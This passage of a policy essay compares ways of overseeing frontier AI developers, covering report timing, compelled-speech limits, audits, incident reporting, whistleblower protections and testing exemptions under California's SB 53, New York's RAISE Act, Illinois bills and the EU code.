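The constitutional objection is harder to assess. American courts generally allow governments to make sellers disclose plain facts about their products, but are more suspicious of laws that make sellers express opinions. A test score is close to a plain fact, but concluding that a model poses an acceptable risk to the world takes much more judgment, and a company might reasonably object to the state dictating how it discusses that risk.

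SB 53 reduces this difficulty by letting companies choose their own thresholds and summarise their own assessments, so the state does not tell them what to conclude. If a law instead prescribed the tests and made every developer report the scores in the same format, the reports would be easier for readers to use, and the requirement might also be easier to defend as a demand for facts. But the law would depend on the state choosing good tests, and those can become obsolete within a year.

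### Rushed reports at release

The Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *Attaching requirements to model releases has serious downsides* (2025), objects to requiring disclosure before a model's release. If a company must finish its safety report before it can release a model, the staff who write it are under intense pressure to finish quickly. They may run fewer tests or have little time to investigate a surprising result. Greenblatt proposes regular reports, such as one every quarter, which would not delay a release and could also cover internal models.

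Regular reports could also record changes to a model's safeguards after its release. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, a bill from February 2025, would have made developers publish a risk assessment at least every 90 days. SB 53 requires summaries for internal models on a similar schedule, but keeps those summaries confidential.

Quarterly reports alone would leave people without information when they start using a model. If releases fall at random times between reports 90 days apart, the average wait is 45 days. Anthropic has twice replaced a Fable model in less than 90 days, so a report could occasionally appear after the company had replaced the model it described.

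Under the EU code, a company that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send an interim report at release and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable. A public version of this compromise could require the main results and conclusions on release day and a fuller report on a fixed date. Staff would have more time for the details, but the company would still have to justify the release before profiting from it.

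### The complaint that disclosure is too weak

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticises transparency laws, arguing that disclosure alone is too weak. A company can publish an honest report about a dangerous model and release it anyway. The state laws let the attorney general punish a company for breaking its own framework, but they do not set a limit on risk that applies to every developer.

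California's governor vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have required developers, before training a model, to have safety protocols and a way to shut the model down. The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended version dropped the ban.

This criticism is right about what publication can achieve, but stronger rules also depend on good information. A regulator cannot set a sensible limit on dangerous capabilities if companies measure them differently or keep the results private.

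The conflict between the two approaches is mainly political. Legislators might pass a weak transparency law and think they have dealt with the problem, or they might use what companies disclose to justify stronger rules later. The history so far supports both possibilities. California and New York weakened their bills to get them passed, but Illinois then added an audit requirement to much the same text. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Illinois House passed the bill by 110 votes to none.

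### What the public would learn from the alternatives

Opponents of wider publication often prefer some other form of oversight. The alternatives differ greatly in how much they would tell the public.

| Alternative | Who sees the details | What the public would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports | A government body | Little, unless the government acts or publishes a summary | The public cannot tell whether the government ignored a warning |
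| Audits by independent or licensed firms | The auditor, and sometimes the government | Whether the company followed its rules | A company can follow weak rules perfectly |
| Incident reports | A government body | In the American states, anonymous annual information | They come after something has gone wrong |
| Whistleblower channels | Senior staff and public authorities | Usually nothing directly, apart from anonymous annual information in California | They depend on an employee noticing a problem and taking a personal risk |
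| Exemptions for companies that accept government testing | The testing agency | Only what the agreement allows | Publication may become something a company can bargain away |

Confidential reports are the best way to handle details that are too dangerous to publish. The EU's model reports are especially useful because they include the methods and samples that system cards usually omit. But the AI Office needs enough skilled people to read them. When the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter presented it in 2025, they urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

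An audit gives the public more because an independent person sees the evidence and publishes a conclusion. Under the Illinois law, the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The report must also describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports usually omitted these details.

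The Illinois auditor checks whether a company complied with the law, not how dangerous its models are. If a framework calls for a poor biology test, an auditor could still find the company compliant for running it as promised. The company also chooses and pays the auditor. Licensing auditors, as Clark and Hadfield proposed, could discourage leniency, but the licence would need to require them to judge the quality of the tests as well as the paperwork.

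Incident reports provide evidence from real events, which can be more convincing than a benchmark. In the American states, though, an incident early in one year may not appear in the public record until the next, and then without the company's name. Only a few companies qualify as large frontier developers, so officials may have to remove much of the detail to keep a report anonymous. Naming the company after a short delay would give the public much more information and rarely help an attacker once the company had fixed the problem.

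Whistleblowers can reveal what a company would leave out of a report, such as a test that managers cancelled or a result they ignored. SB 53 protects employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents when they report serious dangers or violations of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. SB 53's protections do not cover disclosures to journalists, and they exclude some employees who might see something alarming. New York's amended law has no comparable section.

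Exempting companies that accept government testing could reduce public knowledge the most. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect developers who publish a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. Developers could instead qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements or signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

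Government testing may well be more thorough than the testing behind a company's own report. But the EU code does not always require a public summary, and a federal agreement might not require one. Under a bill of this kind, a developer could gain legal protection without the public learning anything about the results. A better version would grant the exemption only if the agency's main conclusion is published, with dangerous details removed.
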